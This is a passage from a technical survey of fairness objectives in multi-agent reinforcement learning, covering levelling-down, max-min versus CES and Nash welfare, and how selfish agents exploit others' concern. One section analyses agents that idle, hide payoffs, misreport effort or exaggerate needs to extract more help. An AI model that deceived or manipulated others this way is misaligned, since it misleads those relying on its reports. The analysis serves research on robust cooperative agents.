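| Max-min | 2 | 2 | None |
| Leximin | 2, then 4, then 10 | 2, then 4, then 4 | Ranks lower |
| Gini-weighted sum (weights 5/9, 3/9, 1/9) | 3.56 | 2.89 | Falls |
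| Nash welfare (geometric mean) | 4.31 | 3.17 | Falls |
| CES with ρ = −1 and equal weights | 3.53 | 3.00 | Falls |

Objectives that minimise the Gini coefficient or the coefficient of variation can reward levelling-down. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between agents' payoffs divided by twice the average payoff, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. Like the SVO angle, both depend only on relative shares, not on how much the group earns. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that minimising the Gini coefficient does not generally lead to a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing. *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, makes a similar criticism of FEN, an early method for training fair groups of agents, because it relies on a measure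 of variation that may not distinguish low variance from low efficiency.

*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) remedies the problem with the Gini coefficient by multiplying the average payoff by one minus the coefficient. For three agents, this product equals both the Gini-weighted sum in the table and the average of the inequity-averse rewards when α + β is two thirds, which is safely below 1.

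The same remedy does not work for the coefficient of variation. The score becomes the average payoff minus the standard deviation, and the score rises from 1.93 to 2.39 when B loses 6 units. The top earner's loss raises this score whenever that agent's payoff is more than one standard deviation above the average.

Max-min gives 2 in both cases, so it does not penalise levelling-down. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (Goel, Hulett and Plaut, 2018) describes max-min as only weakly monotone, meaning that a gain to one agent never lowers the score but may not raise it. For this reason, *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) lists it as violating Pareto optimality.

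Leximin extends max-min with tie-breaks that penalise levelling-down. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that it compares outcomes by their worst-off agents first, then by their second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. No single number can represent this ranking exactly when payoffs vary continuously, so a designer cannot use it directly as a reward.

A Gini-weighted sum sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and multiplies them by fixed weights, with the largest weight on the lowest payoff. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how different weights produce other objectives. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, and a weight of zero on everyone but the worst-off gives max-min. As each weight becomes many times larger than the next, the ranking of outcomes approaches leximin. Levelling-down always lowers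 the score if every weight is positive.

Nash welfare is the product of all payoffs, or equivalently their geometric mean. A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has an exponent ρ that determines how much it favours the worst-off. Wei and colleagues used a CES reward. Nash welfare and CES functions with negative ρ penalise levelling down only while all payoffs are above zero.

### What max-min accepts

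Max-min therefore does not reward levelling down or penalise it. If three agents have payoffs of 100, 100 and 1, destroying 99 units of each larger payoff leaves the score at 1, so the objective gives the agents no reason to cause or prevent the loss. One of the two rich agents could also fine the other, destroying 51 units between them, without changing the reward.

Under max-min, however, any gain at the bottom outweighs any loss at the top. It ranks (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) above (100, 100, 1), although two agents lose 98.9 each so that the third can gain 0.1. The third agent benefits, so this isn't levelling-down. But Parfit considered such absolute priority for the worst-off too extreme on its own. He could not see why the smallest benefit to them should outweigh much greater benefits to others, unless inequality is also objectionable in itself.

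Objectives that penalise levelling-down can still accept the same exchange. Leximin always does. A Gini-weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the lowest payoff and a small weight ε on each of the other two accepts it if ε is below about 0.0005. A CES function with equal weights accepts it if ρ is below about −11.5. Nash welfare ranks (100, 100, 1) higher, with a geometric mean of 21.5 against 1.1. A designer therefore has to rule out pure waste and also choose how much the better-off may lose for each unit the worst-off gains.

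### How max-min affects learning

A max-min reward does not depend on payoffs above the minimum, so part of an agent's learning signal is missing. If A, B and C have payoffs of 4, 10 and 2, neither A nor B gets any more reward for collecting another apple for itself, because their actions affect their reward only by changing what C receives. If A has learned to harvest well, the reward does nothing to preserve that skill while C remains the poorest.

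If C cannot improve, perhaps because it is stuck among bare patches, the group stops learning anything useful. The reward stays at 2 unless A or B falls below 2. Under a Gini-weighted sum, the reward would still rise if A or B earned more.

The same problem arises at the start of training. In a game like Cleanup, where every agent begins with nothing, the minimum stays at zero until every agent has eaten. If each of five agents independently has a 50 per cent chance of eating at least one apple in an episode, all five eat in about 3 per cent of episodes. At least one eats in about 97 per cent, so a reward based on the total would provide a signal far more often.

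The weights also jump when a different agent becomes the worst-off, even though the score itself changes smoothly. If C rises from just below 4 to just above it, all the weight moves from C to A. Two agents with similar payoffs may keep trading places as the worst-off, so each update helps only one of them. A selfish agent can also exploit these weights by keeping its own payoff low.

These jumps slow down optimisation even for a single learner that balances several objectives. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the basic method for such functions only guarantees that error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of iterations. Ten times the accuracy may therefore require a hundred times as many iterations. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) smooths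 the problem by adding a bonus for varied actions. This makes a solution easier to find, but payoffs above the minimum still add nothing to the objective.

### CES functions between the sum and the minimum

A CES function approaches max-min gradually, so a designer can stop before the signal disappears. With positive weights wⱼ that add up to 1, it is

U = (Σ wⱼ · xⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is at most 1 and not exactly 0. Setting ρ to 1 gives a weighted average. As ρ approaches 0 the function approaches Nash welfare, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Differentiating gives the effective weight on agent j:

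wⱼ · (U/xⱼ)^(1 − ρ)

An agent with a payoff below U therefore gets more than its basic weight wⱼ, and an agent with a payoff above U gets less. The exponent 1 − ρ magnifies the difference. The effective weights for payoffs of 4, 10 and 2 with equal basic weights are as follows.

| ρ | U | Weight on C (payoff 2) | Weight on A (payoff 4) | Weight on B (payoff 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
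| Approaching 0 (Nash welfare) | 4.31 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 3.53 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| −5 | 2.48 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.00008 |
| Approaching −∞ (max-min) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B's weight is above zero for any finite ρ, so the function always penalises waste at the top. But at ρ = −5, a unit for C counts for more than 15,000 times as much as a unit for B. In a noisy learning process, B's signal would be practically undetectable, and the group would have much the same problem as under max-min.

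CES functions have a strong theoretical justification. Goel and colleagues report that, when all agents have equal basic weights, CES and Nash welfare are the only functions that meet six conditions, apart from rescalings that leave every ranking unchanged. Two of these conditions are that a gain to one agent always counts as an improvement and that multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

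Mandal and Gan impose a different set of four conditions, which only Nash welfare satisfies. Doubling one agent's payoffs throughout doesn't change which policy is best under Nash welfare, a distinctive advantage when agents' payoffs are in different units. They also prove that the best policy under Nash welfare gives each of n agents at least 1/n of what it would get under the best max-min policy. With five agents this guarantees only a fifth, so Nash welfare can leave the worst-off agent with much less than max-min would.

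### Zero, negative and uncertain payoffs

Nash welfare and many CES functions work badly when payoffs are zero or negative. Nash welfare is the product of the agents' payoffs, so if one agent has nothing, the product stays at zero whatever the others earn. As with max-min, gains to the other agents then go unrewarded. CES functions with ρ below zero have the same problem. Designers often maximise the sum of logarithms instead of the product, but the logarithm of zero is undefined. The sum also weights changes in each agent's payoff by one over that payoff, which gives an agent with 0.01 a weight of 100. Tiny changes to the poorest agent's payoff can therefore dominate learning.

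In the CES formula, the weight on a very poor agent also grows without limit when ρ is between 0 and 1. When ρ is below 0, that weight cannot exceed wⱼ^(1/ρ), which is 3 in the three-agent example at ρ = −1, but the weights on everyone else shrink towards zero.

Negative payoffs are common in games with a fining beam. A product objective ranks two agents with −50 each (a product of 2,500) above two agents with 10 each (a product of 100). *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (2024) avoids this by assigning minus infinity whenever any value is negative, but then a learner cannot tell a small loss from a large one.

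Wei and colleagues calculate one CES value for gains and another for losses, and subtract the second from the first. This keeps the reward finite but reverses the priority among agents with losses, so that smaller losses count more. In Cleanup they set ρ to 0.2, so with equal basic weights, reducing a loss of 1 by a small amount counts about 23 times as much as reducing a loss of 50 by the same amount. If ρ is below 0 and some agents have gains while others have losses, both CES values are zero, so the reward is zero regardless of the size of the gains and losses.

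A Gini-weighted sum avoids these problems because its weights depend only on rank, although the weights still jump when two agents swap ranks. Another option is a smooth approximation to the minimum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a soft version of max-min with a parameter that moves it between the average and the minimum.

The exact formula matters. One possibility is to average the payoffs with weights proportional to e^(−bx), where a larger b gives more weight to low payoffs. With b at 0.5, this average rises from 2.64 to 2.85 when B's payoff drops from 10 to 4, so it rewards levelling-down. A safer formula is

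U = −(1/b) · log(average of e^(−bx))

which falls from 3.54 to 3.09. Its effective weights are always positive and add up to 1, and it accepts zero and negative payoffs. Unlike a CES function, it is sensitive to units: multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect on the relative weights as multiplying b by ten.

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide whether to apply the function to each episode's payoffs or to payoffs averaged over many episodes. Suppose a lottery gives 1 to one of two agents and 0 to the other, with equal chances. Each agent's expected payoff is 0.5, but the Nash welfare of every episode is 0. If the designer averages Nash welfare over episodes, a policy that always gives both agents 0.1 scores higher than the lottery, even though each agent's expected payoff is only a fifth as large. An objective that penalises levelling-down within each episode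 can thus favour a policy that leaves every agent with less on average.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless evaluate each episode separately, because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair every time. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying the function to expected payoffs, which would favour the lottery. The per-episode objective is also harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The problem is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods fairly.

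Even with expected payoffs, Mandal and Gan show that the shortfall during learning can grow exponentially with the number of agents under Nash welfare, whereas their bounds for max-min and Gini-weighted sums do not depend on that number. Much of this difference is a matter of scale, because they measure the Nash welfare shortfall in the product of the agents' returns, which can itself grow exponentially as agents are added.

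## How self-interested agents can exploit another agent's concern for them

If an agent puts a fixed positive weight on a selfish co-player's reward, the co-player can only collect help the agent would have given anyway, but if the weight depends on the state, the co-player can also act to raise it.

### Fixed concern in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose agents A and B play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A's reward is its own payoff plus w times B's. If B cooperates, A's reward is 3 + 3w for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so A cooperates if w is above 2/3. If B defects, A's reward is 5w for cooperating and 1 + w for defecting, so A cooperates if w is above 1/4.

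When w is 2/3 or above, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner defects, takes 5 and leaves it with 0. The same thing happens when w is between 1/4 and 2/3, because a selfish partner always defects and the agent cooperates with partners that defect. But in this range the agent defects against partners that cooperate, so they don't benefit from its concern. In terms of the linear mix, a selfish partner can exploit the agent once the weight on its own payoff falls to 80 per cent, but the agent doesn't cooperate with cooperators until that weight falls to 60 per cent.

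The threshold of 2/3 is an agent's gain from exploiting a cooperator (2) divided by the cooperator's loss (3). The threshold of 1/4 is an agent's loss from cooperating with a defector (1) divided by the defector's gain (4). In the earlier version of the game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both ratios are 1/3, so an agent becomes cooperative and exploitable at the same weight.

An inequity-averse agent, by contrast, does better by defecting against a defector, whatever the values of α and β. If it cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5, so its reward is −5α. If it defects, both get 1, so its reward is 1. With a cooperator, its reward is 3 if it cooperates and 5 − 5β if it defects, so it cooperates if β is above 0.4.

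| Agent | With a cooperator | With a defector | Payoffs when the partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight below 1/4 | Defects | Defects | 1 each |
| Fixed weight between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defects | Cooperates | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Fixed weight above 2/3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Inequity aversion, β above 0.4 | Cooperates | Defects | 1 each |
| Max-min | Cooperates | Defects | 1 each |
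| SVO, target 75°, penalty strength above 3.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Agent 0, partner 5 |

Under SVO, a high target angle makes an agent less likely to harm others, but here it also makes the agent exploitable. An agent with a 75° target is closer to that target when it gets nothing and its partner gets 5 (90°) than when they split the reward equally (45°).

The inequity-averse agent is safe because it places no positive weight on anyone ahead of it. Guilt alone would be enough in this game, because with α at 0 the agent still prefers 1 to 0 and so defects against a defector. A positive α makes the agent willing to lower its own payoff to avoid being exploited. With α at 1, it would rather both agents had −4 than have 0 itself while its partner had 5. That protects it from almost any exploiter, but it also means giving up 4 to reduce someone else's payoff by 9, which is spite if it brings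 no later benefit.

Conditional cooperation can also make a selfish partner cooperate, if the partner moves first and the agent sees its move. A selfish first mover facing an inequity-averse agent with β above 0.4 gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Fehr and Schmidt draw this conclusion for people and cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. A fixed weight on the partner's reward doesn't give a selfish first mover this incentive. If the weight is above 2/3, the first mover gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the weight is between 1/4 and 2/3, it gets 5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

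### One selfish member in a public-goods game

In a pair, an agent can stop cooperating with an exploiter without harming anyone else, but in a larger group it usually can't stop cooperating with a free-rider without also stopping with everyone else.

Fehr and Schmidt prove a result about this for their public-goods game without the punishment stage, where each unit contributed again pays a units to every player. A player for whom a + β is below 1 never contributes, whatever the others do. Let k be the number of such players in a group of n. If

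k/(n − 1) > a/2

then the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone, is for nobody to contribute.

With five players and a return of 0.4, a single selfish member gives 1/4 on the left and 0.2 on the right, so one is enough to end all contributions. Suppose that each player has 10 units. Five inequity-averse players with β above 0.6 can sustain full contributions, which leave each of them with 20. Now replace one with a selfish player that contributes nothing. If the other four carried on, they would have 16 each and the free-rider would have 26. But consider one of the four, with α and β both at 0.8, that cuts its contribution by one unit:

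- It keeps the unit and loses 0.4 in returns, a gain of 0.6.
- The free-rider's lead over it shrinks by 1, which saves 0.8/4 = 0.2 in envy.
- It moves 1 ahead of each of the three other contributors, which costs 3 × 0.8/4 = 0.6 in guilt.

The agent cuts its contribution because doing so raises its reward by 0.2. The gain would still be about 0.1 if α and β were both just below 1, and a higher α increases it. In any group where some agents still contribute, the smallest contributor does better by giving nothing, so agents stop contributing one after another until everyone has 10.

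This defence leaves all five agents worse off. The free-rider ends up with 10, when it could have had 20 by contributing like everyone else, and the other four give up 6 each to avoid being exploited. Their inequity-averse rewards also fall. Each contributor's reward is 16 − 0.8 × 10/4 = 14 while all four contribute, and 10 after the collapse.

The proof relies on α being at least as large as β. If agents had no envy and a β of at least 0.8, they would keep contributing alongside one free-rider, which would then receive the payoff of 26. A second free-rider would still end contributions unless β were at least 1.2. If agents compared running totals, a β of 0.8 could also make those that are ahead refuse to earn more.

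Agents with a fixed weight on others' payoffs don't react to free-riders. An agent that adds w times every other agent's payoff to its own contributes whenever 0.4 + 1.6w is at least 1, which means w is at least 0.375. It would keep contributing even if no one else did, ending with 4 while the others had 14 each.

The proposition depends roughly on the proportion of free-riders, so larger groups can tolerate more of them. With the same return of 0.4, the result applies to a group of twelve only if at least three are free-riders. It applies very often in small groups. Fehr and Schmidt consider groups of four with a return of 0.5, where one free-rider is enough. They estimate, from how preferences vary among people, that only 2.6 per cent of such groups would contain none, and so predict that almost everyone contributes nothing. In the experiments they survey, 73 per cent of subjects contributed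 nothing in the final round, somewhat fewer than the model implies.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

An agent with a fixed weight decides whether to help by comparing the cost with the benefit, regardless of how poor the recipient is. A max-min agent that can share what it has will keep giving until the two have equal amounts, as will an inequity-averse agent in a pair if its β is above 0.5. A recipient can therefore get more from either of these two agents by having less of its own.

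Suppose a donor holds 10 units and always equalises consumption after the recipient chooses whether to work. The recipient holds nothing but could earn 6 units through effort that lowers its own payoff by 4. If the recipient works, the two agents share 16 units and consume 8 each, so its payoff is 4 after subtracting the effort. If it idles, they consume 5 each and its payoff is 5. The recipient therefore idles, and the donor consumes 5 units instead of 8.

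| Donor's rule | If the recipient works | If the recipient idles | Recipient's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise consumption afterwards | Recipient nets 4, donor has 8 | Recipient nets 5, donor has 5 | Idle |
| Give 2 in advance and nothing later | Recipient nets 4, donor has 8 | Recipient nets 2, donor has 8 | Work |
| Equalise consumption minus effort | Recipient nets 6, donor has 6 | Recipient nets 5, donor has 5 | Work |

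Equalising consumption acts like a 50 per cent tax on the recipient's earnings. Working is worthwhile for the pair if it costs less than 6, but the recipient works only if it costs less than 3. If five agents pooled everything equally, each would work only if it cost less than 1.2.

Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025; first published in 1975) distinguishes a passive version from an active one. In the passive version, which the example follows, the donor's payoff depends only on how much it gives, while in the active version the payoff also depends directly on whether the recipient works.

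A donor cannot escape exploitation just by noticing it. A max-min donor's reward falls from 8 to 5 when the recipient idles, but by then sharing equally is still the best the donor can do. Buchanan thought that donors needed the "strategic courage" to withhold help now for the sake of better behaviour later. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, a later analysis, points out that he made no assumption about why the Samaritan helps. It finds that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma, and adds a term for how much the donor dislikes helping someone who gives nothing back. Neither the max-min formula nor the inequity-averse one has such a term.

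A gift fixed in advance solves the problem if the donor can stick to it. In the example, a recipient that has received 2 and expects nothing more will work. But if the recipient idles, the donor has 8 and the recipient has 2, so the donor's reward favours giving 3 more. A recipient that expects the extra gift will idle from the start.

*Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) derives the result for a recipient that can vary its effort continuously. Extra money is worth more to a recipient that earns less, so the donor gives more when the recipient works less. The recipient therefore stops working while extra effort would still be worthwhile if it did not reduce the gift.

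An agent can exploit another's concern even when neither is a charity or a person in need. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) describes one agent free-riding on another's concern wherever their interests overlap. Its examples include a welfare office and its client, and two units of the same organisation. In a group of AI agents, a coordinator that sends help to whichever worker has produced least would give its workers a similar incentive to free-ride.

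The problem also arises when nobody can avoid work but someone can choose when to consume. *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) studies a family over two periods, in which a child may overspend early so that its parent will give it more later. Suppose the child starts with 10 and has no later income, while the parent receives 10 in the second period and then gives the child enough to equalise their consumption. The child prefers steady consumption and ranks outcomes by the product of what it consumes in the two periods. Each unit it saves adds only half a unit to its later consumption, so it saves nothing. It consumes 10 and then 5, a product of 50, and the parent is left with 5. Both would be better off if the parent could bind itself to a gift of 4.2. The child would then save 2.9 and consume 7.1 in each period, a product of 50.4, and the parent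 would have 5.8.

Larger groups give some protection to an inequity-averse donor, but not to a max-min donor. When an inequity-averse donor is ahead of everyone, giving one unit to one recipient narrows that gap by 2 but each of the others by only 1. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that the donor gives only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 in a pair and 0.8 in a group of five.

### The rotten-kid theorem

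The economist Gary Becker reached the opposite conclusion in 1974. He claimed that if a caring head of household gives money to every other member, each member, however selfish, does best by maximising the family's total income (Bergstrom, 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

The argument relies on the head of the family, as donor, deciding how much everyone finally consumes. If every member receives a gift and each consumes more when the family is richer, a selfish child can raise its own consumption only by raising the family's total income. Suppose the donor again equalises consumption, and starts with 10 while the child starts with 4, so that each would get 7. If the child can spend 3 to raise the donor's income by 5, the total rises to 16 and each gets 8, so a selfish child will do it. If the child can seize 3 in a way that costs the donor 5, the total falls to 12 and each gets 6, so it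 will refrain.

The theorem fails in the Samaritan's example because the donor shares the recipient's earnings but not its effort. Bergstrom gives the general condition. If xᵢ is what child i consumes and a stands for everyone's activities, each child's utility must have the form

uᵢ = A(a) · xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

so that activities may change how much a unit of consumption is worth, but only by the same factor for everybody. Otherwise a child can make its own well-being cheaper for the parent to provide than a sibling's, and may do so even at a cost to the family's income. The theorem also fails when children choose between consuming now and later, or when the family faces an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to move.

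The effort example meets this condition, with A equal to 1 and B equal to −4 if the recipient works. Becker's conclusion therefore holds again if the donor equalises consumption minus effort, as in the last row of the table. The recipient consumes 10 and exerts 4 in effort, which leaves it with 6 instead of the 5 it gets by idling, and the donor also has 6 instead of 5.

If a donor equalises everyone's full utility, including its own, each recipient ends up with the same utility, so a selfish recipient wants that shared level to be as high as possible. For trained agents, "full utility" means everything in the reward that each one learns from. If a max-min donor counts only apples but its co-player's reward also includes a small penalty for every movement, the co-player may idle to avoid that penalty.

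*The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) extends the theorem to some cases where children can affect how much it costs to help them. The extension holds only if the parent treats the children's well-being as substitutes, and so shifts its giving towards the others when one child becomes more expensive to help.

Dijkstra shows that the two economic results differ on whether the altruist should move first or last. The altruist gets its preferred outcome by moving first if a selfish agent's action, at the margin, affects only that agent's own payoff, and by moving last if selfish agents cannot change the rate at which the altruist trades its own payoff for theirs. When moving last does not give the altruist its preferred outcome, the result is also inefficient, meaning that another outcome would benefit both the altruist and the selfish agents.

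An agent with state-dependent weights effectively moves last, because its weights respond to payoffs that others have already earned or failed to earn. An agent that no longer updates its policy is closer to moving first. The reassuring half of Becker's theorem is harder to apply, since it requires a donor that can redistribute freely after everyone has acted. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent cannot give apples to others and can help only by cleaning, holding back or leaving a patch to someone else.

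### Ways to change another agent's weight

A selfish agent can move a state-dependent weight in its favour by producing less, hiding or misreporting what it has, timing its payoffs, or lowering expectations and then exceeding them. Some of these tactics require the agent to accept a loss now because it predicts how others will respond. An agent that learns by trial and error alone can find other tactics by accident, as long as the benefit follows soon enough and often enough to affect learning.

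Producing less is the easiest exploit to find because the recipient in the Samaritan's example doesn't need to understand the donor. If it sometimes works and sometimes idles, it will notice that idling earns 5 and working earns 4. Natural selection similarly works by trial and error, without a strategy. In a genetic model that Bergstrom built with Carl Bergstrom, one gene controls behaviour in youth and another controls behaviour as a parent. Offspring tend to act in their parents' genetic interest if parents usually pass the two genes on together, but if the genes often separate, some offspring can "blackmail" their parents into giving them more than is best for the family.

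However, an agent does not always gain by producing less. Suppose that for each unit of output the agent gives up, others replace a share r and the agent saves effort worth e. The agent gains only when r + e exceeds 1. In the example, r is 1/2 and e is 4/6, so the sum is about 1.17. If e is 0, others must replace more than the agent gives up. Whether the recipient learns to idle also depends on timing. Before the donor has learned to give, the recipient nets 2 by working and nothing by idling, so it learns to work. It will later discover that idling is better only if it still experiments after the donor has become generous.

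When weights change abruptly, an agent can gain a lot from a tiny sacrifice. In the earlier group of five with α = 5 and β = 0, agent A gained from fining B when B led by four apples but not when B led by three. If A fines B whenever this raises A's reward, B can avoid losing 50 by leaving one apple uneaten. Under max-min, if help comes in large, all-or-nothing amounts, such as a whole patch left untouched, two agents near the bottom may each cut their output to become the poorer of the two.

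An exploiter does better by hiding payoffs than by not earning them. If the recipient in the Samaritan's example works and conceals the 6 it earns, the donor still gives it 5. The recipient then consumes 11 and nets 7 after effort, compared with 5 for idling and 4 for working openly. A donor that takes effort into account can instead be deceived about how much effort the work takes. Suppose the recipient's effort is really 2 but it reports 4. The donor lets it consume 10 instead of 9, so it nets 8 instead of 7, at the donor's expense.

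Whether agents can discover such deceptions by trial and error depends on how they learn about one another's payoffs. If the training system reads payoffs directly from the environment, agents can't hide them. If an agent can keep resources where others don't see them, it may discover by chance that doing so benefits it. Lying in words more often requires some idea of what the listener will believe, although a system trained on the results of its messages could also gradually learn to exaggerate its needs.

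An agent can exploit the timing of its rewards because comparisons between agents give less weight to older rewards. If running totals keep 90 per cent of their value at each step, ten apples eaten 22 steps ago count for about as much as one apple eaten now. An agent could eat heavily, pause, and soon look poor enough to receive help. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 22 steps away keeps about 80 per cent of its value, so ordinary reinforcement learning could connect the pause with the help that follows. A scheme that takes thousands of steps to produce a benefit would need an agent that plans.

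Some weights depend on how a co-player's behaviour compares with what the agent expected. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an agent gives away a larger share of its reward the more a co-player's action exceeds the agent's prediction. This rule is meant to protect the agent from exploitation. The share is highest when the agent was certain of the worst action and the co-player took the best one. If a single co-player can either help or not, and the agent predicts help with probability p, then helping earns the co-player a share of 1 − p and not helping earns nothing.

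If the predictions are accurate, a co-player that helps a fraction p of the time receives an average share of p(1 − p). This share is highest, at 0.25, when the co-player helps half the time, and zero when it always helps. An agent could learn by trial and error that helping unreliably benefits it, but it would need a deliberate strategy to build up a bad reputation over many rounds and then surprise everyone at an important moment.

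### Concern makes threats less credible

Repeated play is the usual defence against exploitation. Two selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above can sustain cooperation if each threatens to defect for ever once the other defects. Defecting first gains an agent 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round, so the threat works if there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round each time.

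An altruist may be unable to make the same threat. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals. In this game, an agent with a fixed weight w values punishing a defector at 1 + w and being exploited at 5w. Once w passes 1/4, it prefers to be exploited, and a partner that knows this can defect without being punished. The agent's own payoff is then 0 in each round, whereas a selfish agent in its place could have got 3.

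A patient altruist may still punish for a while to restore cooperation. With w at 1/2, each round of punishment reduces its reward from 2.5 to 1.5, but each later round of mutual cooperation raises it from 2.5 to 4.5. Because it punishes for the sake of this later gain, it will stop if the partner keeps defecting long enough to make restoring cooperation look hopeless. An inequity-averse agent prefers to defect against a defector even in the last round, so its willingness to punish doesn't depend on future cooperation.

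Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists may take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. The donor in the Samaritan's example could put 8 of its 10 units out of reach, leaving at most 2 to give. Suppose this destroys 2 of the 8. If the recipient then idles, it gets only 2. If it works, the donor gives 1, each consumes 7, and the recipient nets 3, so it chooses to work. The donor ends up with 7 instead of 5 despite the waste, but the recipient it cares about nets 3 instead of 5.

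### When concern for others benefits the agent that has it

In some games an agent raises its own long-run payoff by caring about its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for the two-player Stag Hunt. Suppose that hunting together pays each player 2, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it believes its partner is at least 75 per cent likely to hunt. An agent that gives both payoffs equal weight also counts its partner's loss from hunting alone, so it hunts if it believes that likelihood is at least 37.5 per cent. As it hunts more often, the partner learns that hunting is safe and joins in.

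In a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner joins a prosocial agent in hunting because hunting is the best response to a hunter. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner's best response to a cooperator is to defect, so the agent's concern only makes it easier to exploit. Even in Stag Hunts, the benefit of concern depends on the group. In simulations with five agents, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could have a large effect. Even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference when every agent played with every other, or when the laziest member determined the outcome for all.

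An agent can also change its partner's incentives by giving it part of its actual payoff. An other-regarding reward transfers nothing to the partner, because it only changes the reward that the agent itself learns from. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents commit before a game to transfer a share of whatever they earn, so that the recipients benefit when the giver does well. They note that the giver can make a net profit by doing this.

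Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A and B are both selfish and A commits to giving B 30 per cent of its payoff. A still does best by defecting. B now gets 1.5 by cooperating, which is its share of A's 5, and 1.3 by defecting, so it cooperates. A keeps 3.5 and B gets 1.5. Both do better than under mutual defection, where each gets 1, but their total is 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. Each must hand over at least 40 per cent of its payoff to make cooperation the best choice for both, whatever the other does.

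The commitment has to be binding because A would rather keep the full 5 once B has cooperated. Willis and colleagues don't specify how to enforce it, but suggest legal contracts or, in some settings, concern for reputation.

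## Groups trained with inequity aversion or a target share

The spite and refusal thresholds mark when an agent gains reward by harming others or turning down a payoff. Only training experiments can show whether agents learn to do either, because that also depends on how they explore and how others respond. In the experiments below, an apple is worth the same to every agent, unlike in the Harvest experiment by Demir and colleagues.

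### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested the guilt and envy penalties separately. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high return. The envy penalty did not help in this game. In Harvest, groups with the guilt penalty did only slightly better than selfish agents, while the envy penalty brought a much larger improvement, even when just one of the five agents had it.

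Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty fastest by clearing waste, because apples then grow for the others. In Harvest, the guilt penalty changes with every apple that anyone eats, so it is a noisy signal of when to hold back. Fines from envious agents are more useful in Harvest than in Cleanup, because they arrive just after someone has taken too much, but an agent fined for eating apples does not learn to clean.

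Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest removed its benefit. The penalties therefore seem to work largely by giving agents an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up in payoffs much later.

The envious agents preserved the apples in Harvest but lost much of their return to fining. The group's return after fines was far below the number of apples it ate, and only the beam can lower payoffs in this game, so the whole gap is the loss from fining. A large loss is expected given the spite threshold, because with α at 5 in a group of five, an agent that trails everyone gains from fining anyone who leads it by about four apples or more. But the total does not show how many fines deterred overharvesting and how many only reduced payoffs.

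The threshold may also help explain why one envious agent was enough. The cycle of mutual fining calculated earlier needs two envious agents. If the other four are selfish, any that fires back loses 1 and gains nothing immediately.

Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt led to cooperation only when nearly every agent in the group had it.

Their clearest example of harm without benefit comes from a smaller game with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room can press a button that removes every apple its co-player has not yet collected. Selfish agents left the button alone, but envious agents pressed it, although they neither gained nor lost apples by doing so. The richer agent cannot do anything to its neighbour, so neither deterrence nor revenge explains the result. Because the envious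 agents gave up no apples, this is levelling-down rather than spite, and any α above zero makes pressing the button worthwhile. In a companion game, agents with a guilt penalty gave away apples from their own store.

### Populations that aim for a target share

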